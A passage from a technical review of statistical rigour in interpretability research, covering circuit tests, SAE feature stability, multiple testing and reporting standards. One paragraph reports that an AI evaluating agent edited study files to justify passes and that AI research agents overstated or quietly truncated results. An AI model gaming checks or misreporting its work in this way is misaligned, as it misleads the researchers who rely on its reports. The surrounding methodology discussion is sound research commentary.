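Causal abstraction is supposed to be stricter because it tests an explanation by intervening on the network. The researcher first writes down an algorithm. For the IOI task, it might have one variable for whether the first or second name is repeated. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the second name is repeated, so the answer is "Juana".

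She then trains an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. To test the map, she replaces those coordinates with their values from a prompt in which the first name occurs again, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. The algorithm now predicts "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer.

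Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always give different activations and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. A flexible enough map can then distinguish every input by its activation and move that activation to wherever it will produce the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

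The proof assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't cover random networks, but the experiments do. With a flexible map, they aligned the algorithm for the IOI task with randomly initialised Pythia models at 100 per cent accuracy, for every size they tested from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also align it, less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

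The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may learn part of it themselves.

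A map trained on one set of names also failed on prompts with different names. The perfect scores therefore depended on reusing names from training, much as a probe can score well on random labels by memorising words. Testing on new names would have revealed the problem even without using a random network.

### Circuits against random circuits

A random network is less useful for testing a circuit. A random GPT-2 has no real preference for "Mary" over "John", so a circuit has no behaviour to reproduce. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) instead mostly compares circuits with random parts of the trained model. It tests two compiled Tracr circuits and four from trained models: IOI, Greater-Than, the Python documentation circuit and an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before.

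If a circuit is good, the first three tests in the table should not reject the null hypothesis, and the last two should.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result for the four circuits from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 per cent of prompts | Rejected for all four |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Rejected for all but induction |
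| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a randomly added one, over 90 per cent of the time | Rejected for some edges in IOI and Greater-Than, for none in induction; unclear for documentation |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 per cent of the time | Rejected for all four |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90 per cent of the time | Rejected for all but documentation |

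The Tracr circuits gave the expected results. Shi and colleagues count the documentation circuit as passing the minimality test in their main results, but they report in their appendix that fewer than half of its edges can be distinguished from random ones.

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that scores 3.99 on every prompt where the model scores 4 fails, because it never beats the model. But the real circuits weren't close to passing. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24 per cent of prompts, and the others did so on at most 10 per cent. Passing the independence test is weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often it misses a real dependence.

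The sufficiency results are more encouraging. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, so their scores are very unlikely to be due to luck. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

In the necessity test for these two circuits, ablating the whole model oddly did less damage than ablating only the circuit when the replacement activations came from corrupt prompts, but not when they were zeros. Damage from removal therefore can't be the only measure of a circuit's quality.

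### Is a random network a fair comparison?

One objection is that a random network isn't much like a dead salmon, because it still passes on information about its input. Heap and colleagues raise this themselves. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer with random weights $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse code $z$ is the same even though the directions have changed, so an SAE that recovers $z$ has found something real. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, random layers with a non-linear step even seemed to make the data sparser. The experiments don't establish which effect explains the results for transformers.

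This is a good defence of SAEs as a way to describe activations, but it doesn't support the claim that a well-described feature shows what a model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the same point about parts of speech, where much of the information is already in the token embeddings. It treats the trained model's improvement over the random one as the result that matters.

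The opposite objection is that beating a random network is too easy. Training changes almost everything about a network, so a higher score doesn't show that it learned the particular mechanism in question. More specific comparisons change less at a time:

| Comparison | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
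| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model learned about individual tokens | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block reinitialised | What the other blocks learned | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | All lengths and angles | Is the finding tied to particular neurons or directions? |
| Early checkpoint | The effects of early training | Did the finding appear along with the ability? |
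| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could the method find this pattern in meaningless labels? |

Some of these comparisons suit only certain claims. Rotating the activations can test a claim that one particular neuron represents a concept, but it can't test a linear probe retrained afterwards, because rotating the probe's direction in the same way gives exactly the same predictions. Reinitialising a block may feed later layers activations unlike any they received in training, so a finding could disappear because of general damage.

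A probe that does better on real labels than on shuffled ones has found a real pattern, but the model may not have learned it. A probe on the random BERT should pass this test on sentiment, because the network's activations still contain information about the words. Comparing the trained model with a random network tests whether the result depends on training.

For a mechanism such as the IOI circuit, an early checkpoint may be the most informative comparison. A Pythia checkpoint from just before the name mover heads appear has learned a lot about language but should lack those heads. If a method finds the full mechanism there, it is probably detecting something else. The result would be ambiguous with a later checkpoint, because the mechanism might already have partly formed.

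## How should uncertainty in these experiments be measured and reported?

### Audits of published work

Researchers often report a match rate, a faithfulness score or a probe's accuracy without saying how much it might change with other prompts or training runs. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that checks interpretability studies by rerunning their code, and tried it on 30 studies. People wrote ten of these, including Gurnee and colleagues' study of universal neurons. AI research agents produced the other 20, ten repeating known results such as the IOI circuit and ten exploring open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm.

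The agent evaluated each study three times against a checklist and counted an item as passed only if it passed all three times. More than 90 per cent of the studies failed at least one item on reproducibility. Checks on the code failed 60 per cent of the time on average, often because of missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. The code was probably less broken than this suggests, because these checks also penalise repeated code, and human reviewers agreed with the agent about repetition only 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

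Another group of items compared each study's plan, results and conclusions. Studies most often failed the item on statistical significance, which required error bars, confidence intervals or tests for the main results and an explanation of what variation they capture. All 20 studies by AI agents failed this item, as did four of the ten by people. The failure rate for studies by people is very uncertain, because even if the ten were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all such studies that fail would run from about 12 to 74 per cent.

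Some of the problems could not be seen in the write-ups. One AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not said so. Another concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" an IOI circuit that recovered −4.2 per cent of the model's logit difference. The evaluating agent needs supervision too. In early runs it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, and it missed 20 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, although it found 51 that the reviewers had missed.

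In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems the central claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the code, and had them design and run their own tests. Human experts gave the best system, the group's own, 83 to 92 per cent for its use of data, design, execution and analysis. These scores measure how carefully the system worked, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A system could contradict the original paper and still score well if it explained the discrepancy plausibly. The group also compares scores across nine research topics, but 16 papers average fewer than two per topic.

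A third audit, Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), examined assumptions instead of error bars. It checked ten well-known papers, including the original IOI study, for a section stating what must be true for the evidence to single out the proposed mechanism, for example that patching one pathway doesn't activate a dormant one. None had such a section, though six discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't estimate how common the problem is. They report the same result for 30 papers in a follow-up, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't be expected to include such a section.

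### What counts as one observation

Before calculating an interval, a researcher has to decide what would vary if someone repeated the study. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42 per cent came from matching 32,768 features between two SAEs. Treating every feature as a separate observation gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, but all the features come from one pair of training runs, so this standard error is almost no guide to what another pair would give. Estimating the variation between pairs requires more runs. Three SAEs provide three pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each SAE belongs to two of them.

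The right unit depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the study has to vary |
|---|---|
| This circuit explains how GPT-2 small does the IOI task | Prompts and sentence templates |
| SAEs trained this way find this feature | SAE training runs |
| Models trained this way learn this circuit | Model training runs |
| This probe detects deception | Kinds of deception and ways of eliciting it |

A million prompts run through one copy of GPT-2 small still provide only one observation for the third claim.

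Dalili and Mahdavi's paper includes a checklist with a question about which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the train-test split. They answered that they ran three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. Three runs are common in this field, but they give only a rough estimate of the mean. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side, so an error bar of one standard deviation makes the result look much more certain than it is.

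### Prompts that share a template

Prompts from the same template tend to give similar results, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. If each template has $m$ prompts and the correlation between results within a template is $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 15 templates with 20 prompts each and a within-template correlation of 0.3. The denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. If a circuit gives the right answer on 80 per cent of them, the usual formula for independent prompts gives a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. The corrected margin is about 12.

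Writing more prompts for the same templates hardly helps. With 15 templates and this correlation of 0.3, the effective number of prompts cannot exceed 15/0.3, or 50. Thirty templates with ten prompts each would also make 300 prompts, but the effective number would be about 81. Noël's probe directions are an extreme case, because adding tasks hardly changed them.

The bootstrap has the same problem if it resamples individual prompts. To include the variation between templates, it should resample whole templates with all their prompts. Even then, it can't show how the results would differ for kinds of sentences that none of the templates cover.

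### Features that never came back

Suppose a researcher trains two more SAEs and finds no match for a particular feature in either. It would be natural to call the feature unstable. But if its true reappearance probability is $p$, it will be missing from all of $n$ other runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For two other runs the bound is 78 per cent, so a feature that usually comes back could still have been missing from both. The bound is 31 per cent for eight other runs, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment with nine SAEs, and about 3 per cent for the 95 other runs that Gerasimov and colleagues had.

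The same calculation applies to features that reappear in every run. Lim and colleagues defined a stable feature as one with a match in both of two other runs. Two matches out of two show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the probability of reappearance is at least 22 per cent. Showing that it is at least 90 per cent would require matches in 29 runs out of 29.

These bounds are for a feature chosen in advance. If all 16,384 features in a dictionary had a reappearance probability of 80 per cent, about 655 of them would be missing from both of two other runs, and it would be wrong to pick those out afterwards and call them unstable. The bounds also assume that the runs are independent, and they cover only the uncertainty due to whatever changed between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same activations in the same order every time, so their 3 per cent applies to new starting weights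 but not to new data.

### Testing a whole dictionary

Searching an SAE for features related to deception involves thousands of tests. If a researcher compares each of 16,384 features on deceptive and honest prompts and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05, about 819 will pass even if none is related to deception. If 100 features really do differ and the test finds them all, about 914 will pass, and nearly nine in ten of those will be false positives.

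The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 per cent. This correction suits a claim about one particular feature but may miss many weaker effects.

A search for candidates can usually tolerate a few mistakes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features selected. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

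$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the permitted rate, then accepts that feature and every one before it. Take five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6, with $q$ set to 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three features pass. Bonferroni would accept only the first. The standard guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a certain way, which researchers can't take for granted with overlapping SAE features.

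*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, a method designed for correlated variables. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A feature passes only if it predicts the label better than its copy does, by a margin set to control the false-discovery rate. The method can't handle tens of thousands of features at once, so the paper first keeps only those with the highest average activation. That step ignores the labels, so it doesn't favour false positives, but it could discard a feature that fires only on rare cases of deceit. The paper uses "real" to mean informative about the label, so a "real" feature may still be missing from another SAE.

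Correcting for multiple tests also increases the number of random networks or shuffled labellings a comparison needs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random networks are enough for a single test at the 5 per cent level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. After a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features, each test would need more than 327,000. Shuffling labels that many times may be feasible with stored activations, but running that many random networks is not. A more practical approach is to select a few features on one dataset and test only those on another.

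### Choosing the best layer

Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose the layer and measure its accuracy on the same examples, the reported accuracy will tend to be too high, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70 per cent at each of 12 layers, and the test set has 100 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 77.5 per cent on average. In practice, probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors on the same examples, so the bias would be smaller.

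The same thing happens when a researcher picks the best SAE feature, sparsity setting, circuit size or random seed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a precedent in brain imaging, where non-independent analyses produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the researcher had chosen the layer before seeing the results. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, mention selective inference, a family of methods that adjust for such choices, and caution that good estimates don't guarantee valid measures of uncertainty.

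The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another set that shares no templates with the first. When data are scarce, cross-validation can repeat this with different splits, as long as the layer is chosen again within each split. A control with shuffled labels also has to repeat the layer choice, as Noël's did.

### Stopping when the result looks good

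Researchers often check a result while the experiment is still running and stop once it looks clear. This is another form of selection, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods for it to tests such as activation patching. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance, a simple interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

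to either side of the average, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. At 95 per cent confidence, 738 tests give a margin of 0.05. If the researcher wants to look after every test and stop at any time, the permitted error has to cover every possible stopping point. Asiaee's simplest way of doing this replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, which widens the margin at 738 tests to about 0.11. A more complicated method, which takes account of how much the scores vary, cut the cost of confirming a result by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

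Asiaee also requires researchers to state which prompts and interventions the average covers. For example, swapping a random 10 per cent of an activation's parts tests a different claim from swapping a random half. The intervals assume independently drawn prompts, so 20 prompts from one template would make them too narrow. They also need a bounded score, and Asiaee's patching score caps recovery at 100 per cent. The cap would hide a circuit that overshoots the full model, as the IOI circuit does under some ablations.

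### Is 0.8 a good threshold for circuits?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a threshold of 0.8 for the mean Jaccard index, computed over at least 100 resampled datasets, and say that a principled threshold needs wider discussion. A circuit that falls below 0.8 isn't necessarily wrong, but they recommend that researchers add a caveat about its structure.

Small circuits fail the threshold more easily. If a circuit has three edges, two of which always appear while the third alternates evenly between two candidates, half of the pairs of resampled circuits will be identical and the other half will share two edges out of four. The mean index is 0.75, so the circuit fails. A circuit with 100 edges could have about 20 such uncertain places and still pass. The difference is partly justified, because a third of the smaller circuit is uncertain and only a fifth of the larger one. But a six-edge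 circuit passes with one uncertain place (0.86) and fails with two (0.73), so whether a very small circuit passes can depend on one edge.

The threshold is too lenient for very large circuits because it would count even random ones as stable. Two random circuits that each keep 90 per cent of a model's edges will share about 81 per cent of all the edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.82.

The index also treats every edge as equally important. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit might have a stable core and a changing periphery, which a single average can't show. Reporting how often each edge appears across the resampled datasets would show it without any further runs. Méloux and colleagues also recommend repeating the search with different settings and strengths of corruption.

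### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because that work is meant to generate hypotheses. For a claim that other people will rely on, the audits and calculations above suggest the following minimum.

For every finding:

- what varied, what stayed fixed, and how many independent runs, templates or models there were
- an interval for the main result, how the researcher calculated it, and which source of variation it covers
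- how many features, layers, settings and prompt sets the researcher tried, including those that didn't work, and any correction for multiple tests
- which data the researcher used to make choices and which to test them
- the code and seeds, and how the researcher tuned both the proposed method and its competitors, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also considers part of the minimum

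For features:

- the number of other SAEs with a match, with an interval, such as "76 of 95 runs, 80 per cent, interval 71 to 87"
- the matching rule and threshold, and whether the runs differed in starting weights, data order or training text
- for a whole dictionary, both the mean similarity and the share above the threshold, with the number of dead features

For circuits:

- the ablation, the corrupt prompts and the formula for the score
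- faithfulness on prompts that the search didn't use, next to the scores of an empty circuit and of random circuits of the same size
- how often each edge appears when the bootstrap redraws whole templates, and the mean Jaccard index next to the value expected by chance

For probes:

- accuracy on each test dataset separately, next to the score from always guessing the most common label
- how the researcher chose the layer, with the same choice repeated in every control
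- an interval that treats templates or datasets as the units, if the claim extends to new ones

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) needs only one short paragraph to specify what each reported probability counts, give the type of interval and the number of resamples, and disclose that each audit of a language model was run only once. It also states that each certificate's error level applies to its own claim, so readers can tell that the chance of at least one mistake across all the claims may be higher.

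## What would passing a stability test show about a mechanistic claim?

### What to decide before the test

Suppose a researcher has found a feature for legal language in one SAE trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and she claims that SAEs trained this way reliably find it. Before she trains any more of them, she should write down five things:

1. the claim, including the model, the layer and the type of SAE it covers
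2. the changes it should survive, such as new starting weights, a new data order and a new sample of web text
3. the measure of agreement, such as a cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in the new SAE
4. the threshold, such as a match in at least 18 of 20 new runs
5. the null, which is how often a match would occur by chance, for example after randomly rotating the new dictionaries

Exactly 18 matches would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the feature's reappearance probability is at least 72 per cent.

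Without a threshold fixed in advance, a researcher could find 12 matches and report that the feature "usually" comes back, or lower the required cosine until 18 runs passed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a numerical bar set before the analysis has failed in a specific way, and that nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim. The paper credits three of its most useful results to such bars, including the finding that, when training had nearly converged, attribution patching scores ran opposite to the measured effects of patching. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also asks for clear failure criteria, along with a stable causal unit and predictable effects from intervening on it, and judges that many current interpretations fall short.

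The changes listed for a stability test should not alter what the claim means. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. This counts against a claim that the neurons matter under any ablation, but not against a claim about resampling only. Researchers can make almost any claim pass by excluding enough changes, so the list has to be as broad as the claim they publish.

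Results can also vary with hardware. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies interventions that produce the expected answer through the wrong pathway. Its conclusions held across three seeds on the larger models. But rerunning one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different GPU changed several AUROCs for successful interventions by up to 0.21, so the paper reports only averages over many configurations.

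### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Changes it should survive | Evidence it needs besides stability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This direction predicts or steers X | New prompts, wordings and datasets | A better score than a simple baseline or a random direction | The advantage disappears on new prompts |
| The model represents X | The same, plus other probe designs and training samples | A better score than random networks get, and an intervention if "represents" means "uses" | Random networks do just as well |
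| This is a circuit for X | New prompts for the same task, under the stated ablation | Higher faithfulness than random circuits of the same size | The circuit fails on new prompts |
| This is the only circuit for X | Other search methods, settings and samples | A deliberate search for rivals | A different circuit does just as well |
| These are all the features | Other seeds, dictionary sizes, SAE designs and training texts | An estimate of how much the method misses | The list lacks a feature that the model uses |

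A researcher who steers a model with an SAE direction only needs to know that it works on prompts she hasn't tried. The direction doesn't have to reappear in another SAE, because she can keep using the copy she has. Whether it reappears across seeds matters once she claims that SAEs generally find it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims in a related way, using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as "this direction predicts X". The second covers the effects of interventions, such as "this direction steers X". The top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the paper compared the rung each claim's wording implied with the rung the method behind it could support.

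Passing a stability test repeatedly isn't enough to show that a circuit is the only one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* looked for alternative circuits by testing every subset of a reported group of neurons, in pretrained language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The search was limited to the reported group, so it couldn't rule out alternatives elsewhere in the model.

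Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification." A high faithfulness score helps validate a circuit, but identifying it as the mechanism requires assumptions that exclude the alternatives. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

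### Claims of absence

An auditor who says that a model has no feature for deceit is making a claim like the one in the last row of the table. Suppose the model does represent deceit and each SAE run has a 50 per cent chance of finding the feature. Three independent runs will all miss it one time in eight. If each run has only a 10 per cent chance, it takes 29 runs to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5 per cent.

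Nobody knows how likely a run is to find a feature that no one has seen. The average of about 0.75 that Gerasimov and colleagues measured doesn't apply to such features, because it covers only features that had already turned up in a run, and easily found features turn up more often. For example, if 1,000 features each had a 0.9 probability of being found in a run and another 1,000 each had a probability of 0.1, a typical run would find about 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. The features in that run would have an average reappearance probability of 0.82, but three runs together would still miss about 730 of the 2,000.

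Runs can also all miss the same concept, as the SAEs trained on web text did with refusal. Small dictionaries can cause this too. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 features on artificial data with 800 true features, in ten groups that varied in frequency. The number of SAE features representing a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group one-tenth as common as another got about 4 per cent as many features. Training more seeds at the same dictionary size would tend to leave the same rare groups underrepresented, and auditors often care about rare concepts.

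The feature may be in the dictionary but not fire when it should. Barez and colleagues illustrate this problem, called feature absorption, with a feature for words that start with S. It may not fire on "short" because a separate feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. An auditor who tested the S feature on "short" would wrongly conclude that it wasn't the one she wanted. Barez and colleagues suggest that probes and other supervised methods may be more reliable than an SAE when researchers already know which concept they want.

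A claim that something is absent is more useful with an estimate of what the test could have missed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives such an estimate for its finding that Pythia models seem to copy rare and common tokens in the same way. Depending on the model, its main test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026. The paper also reports a check on models known to contain a difference. An auditor could do the same by training several models to deceive in known ways and reporting how many her search caught. The result would still depend on how closely those models resembled the one she was auditing.

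### When runs agree on an artefact

Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs could have disagreed. If a real feature would appear in every run and an accidental one in 5 per cent of runs, five matches in five new runs are more than 3 million times as likely if the feature is real. But if a quirk of the training text produces an artefact in 90 per cent of runs, the same five matches are only 1.7 times as likely for a real feature as for the artefact. The remedy is to change the training text, because more seeds would add very little.

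A shared starting point also produces agreement, as with Gemma Scope's single seed and the common cluster centres of archetypal SAEs. The analysis itself can do the same. Anani and colleagues describe their certified circuits as "stable by construction". Leaving out every doubtful component is a sensible way to avoid weak claims, but it also raises the overlap between circuits. A finding can also recur in trained models without being something they learned, because the structure of the input text survives even in random networks.

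A component can also have a perfectly stable effect that has little to do with the claimed behaviour. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how consistent an effect is across paraphrases of a prompt. If $s$ is the drop in performance from ablating the component on each paraphrase, the score for that prompt is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[s]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

Drops of 1 and 3 give a score of 0.8, and equal drops of 2 give a score of 1. A component that the model needs for all grammatical text could score 1 on the IOI task, because ablating it would reduce performance equally on every paraphrase.

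Their separate measure of specificity would detect this. It divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all behaviours tested. If ablation equally damages the IOI task and three others, specificity is only 0.25. Barez and colleagues therefore treat stability as one of five things to evaluate, alongside causal validity, completeness, human interpretability and whether a method's importance scores match real effects.

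### When correct findings disagree

An unstable result can still be correct. Two SAEs may have learned different bases for the same subspace, and two circuits may use redundant pathways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its comparison of rare and common tokens on subject-verb agreement. The circuits again had different edges, but the edges that most of them shared recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models. *Explanation Multiplicity* found the opposite on its own task, where circuits from different defensible analyses were not functionally interchangeable. To tell whether a disagreement is harmless, a researcher therefore has to run each circuit on the prompts that produced the other and see whether it still works.

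That test must keep only the edges in each circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge from any component in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits could then seem interchangeable only because the test had restored most of the model around both.

An unstable finding can also be defended by describing it more coarsely. Two circuits with different edges may still share heads, and two with different heads may still share layers. Any two circuits agree at the level of the whole model, so agreement at that level is uninformative. The coarser claim is legitimate when it still rules something out and passes a new test against its own null. For a shared subspace, the null is the overlap expected from a random subspace of the same size, which can be large.

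### Must features be consistent to be useful?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize consistency when evaluating SAEs. When dictionaries from different runs match, people can reuse feature labels instead of labeling each new dictionary from scratch. Consistency also gives outsiders some reason to trust a dictionary trained on private data they can't inspect.

They accept that exploring a single run has value, but want stability measured before anyone uses features to support claims about causes or safety. They answer the objection that circuits matter more than individual features by saying that circuits become hard to validate if the features they are built from change from run to run. This is a fair point about circuits made of SAE features, but it doesn't apply to the original IOI circuit, whose parts are attention heads.

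Part of their position can be tested. They claim that good design and training can make features highly consistent without forcing runs to agree. Evidence that high consistency always requires a serious loss of accuracy would count against their position, as would evidence that inconsistent features work equally well for safety checks. In their artificial data, PW-MCC was usually a lower bound on how well an SAE had recovered the true features, but it can't be interpreted that way when runs start from the same dictionary.

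Paulo and Belrose see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide up the activation space, in which each category can be divided again. They reject the idea that a network has one objective list of features for an SAE to find. Refuting their view would require showing that independently trained SAEs of different sizes and designs converge on the same features as they improve. A high average similarity between SAEs of one size wouldn't be enough. Paulo and Belrose saw agreement fall as SAEs got larger.

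The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable. Paulo and Belrose could agree with that without accepting that the parts are unique. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting how stable they are.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs do worse than simpler methods when the user already has a concept in mind, as in probing or steering, but are powerful tools for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. In one of their examples, taken from earlier work, Movva and others trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, picked the features that best predicted how much attention a headline got, and had a language model describe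 them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more attention.

Researchers can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. This check would reveal if the feature had missed half of the headlines about protests. Peng and colleagues therefore think unreliable features do less harm in discovery than in detection or steering, where errors affect the result directly. The same reasoning applies to an experiment on how a model writes rhyming couplets. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme. The evidence for planning came from further interventions, so it didn't depend on whether another run would contain the same feature.

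Later checks remove false discoveries but can't recover concepts that the SAE missed. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to look for undesirable behaviour in language models. A discovery from a single run could be valuable for this purpose, but finding no such behaviour wouldn't show that the model is free of it. Their case for SAEs would weaken if simpler methods generated equally good hypotheses, but in tests by Movva and others, SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting and other baselines.

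### Stability across the whole analysis

The broadest demand comes from statistics, where Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, propose judging data analysis by predictability, computability and stability (PCS). Predictability means checking the analysis against reality, for example by testing its predictions on data it hasn't used. Computability covers whether the analysis is feasible, and also includes simulations designed to resemble the data. Stability means that a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the data, the model and the human choices made during the analysis.

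*PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) describes a Berkeley course in which students cleaned the same medical dataset after guidance from a clinician. The students handled missing and inconsistent entries in very different ways, and predictive performance varied about as much between their versions as it did across bootstrap samples of each version. The choice of prompts, layer and scoring rule plays a similar role in interpretability, and a study that varies only the seed leaves those choices untested.

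PCS puts the reality check first. For circuits, this would mean discarding any that fail on new prompts and then asking what the remaining ones have in common. A contradictory analysis therefore counts against the conclusion only if it is reasonable and passes the reality check. The framework itself would be in doubt if stable conclusions failed on new data as often as unstable ones. Yu and Kumbier report that their inference method did well in simulations with misspecified models, but such simulations can't show how well it would do on language models.

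The weak point is the word "reasonable", because a critic can always propose one more change and a defender can always call it unreasonable. For Rewolinski and Yu, which changes are reasonable depends on the context of the problem, and analysts must document their choice. They also worry that registering a study in advance can prevent unexpected discoveries, so they encourage researchers to explore openly and then gather strong evidence. A five-part plan fits this approach if the researcher writes it after exploring and before collecting the data for the final test.

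### What testing costs

Rewolinski and Yu recommend stability checks as often as resources allow. Some checks on circuits take almost no extra compute. Edge attribution patching scores each prompt separately, so a researcher can store the scores and average them again for each of 100 bootstrap datasets without rerunning the model. Only measuring each circuit's faithfulness requires new runs. With ACDC, each edge removed affects the next choice, so 100 datasets would require 100 full searches.

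SAEs take more compute. Training one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B takes very roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token to run the model and another 6 billion to train the SAE. More SAEs can reuse the same activations, so each adds only the 6 billion, but their agreement then provides no evidence about new data.

Testing whether a retrained model would contain the same mechanism takes far more computation. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Repeating that for the 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly 4,000 times as much computation as training the first SAE on 8 billion tokens. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024), which applies PCS to large medical models, notes that retraining to test such choices can be prohibitively expensive for people who use a model but didn't build it. Barez and colleagues say that running their full five-part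 evaluation can also be prohibitively expensive in large studies.

It makes sense to start with the test that could refute the claim with the least work. If a probe fails on reworded prompts, there is no need for a multi-seed study. If retraining a large model is too expensive, a finding that passes every other test still supports a claim, but only about that model.
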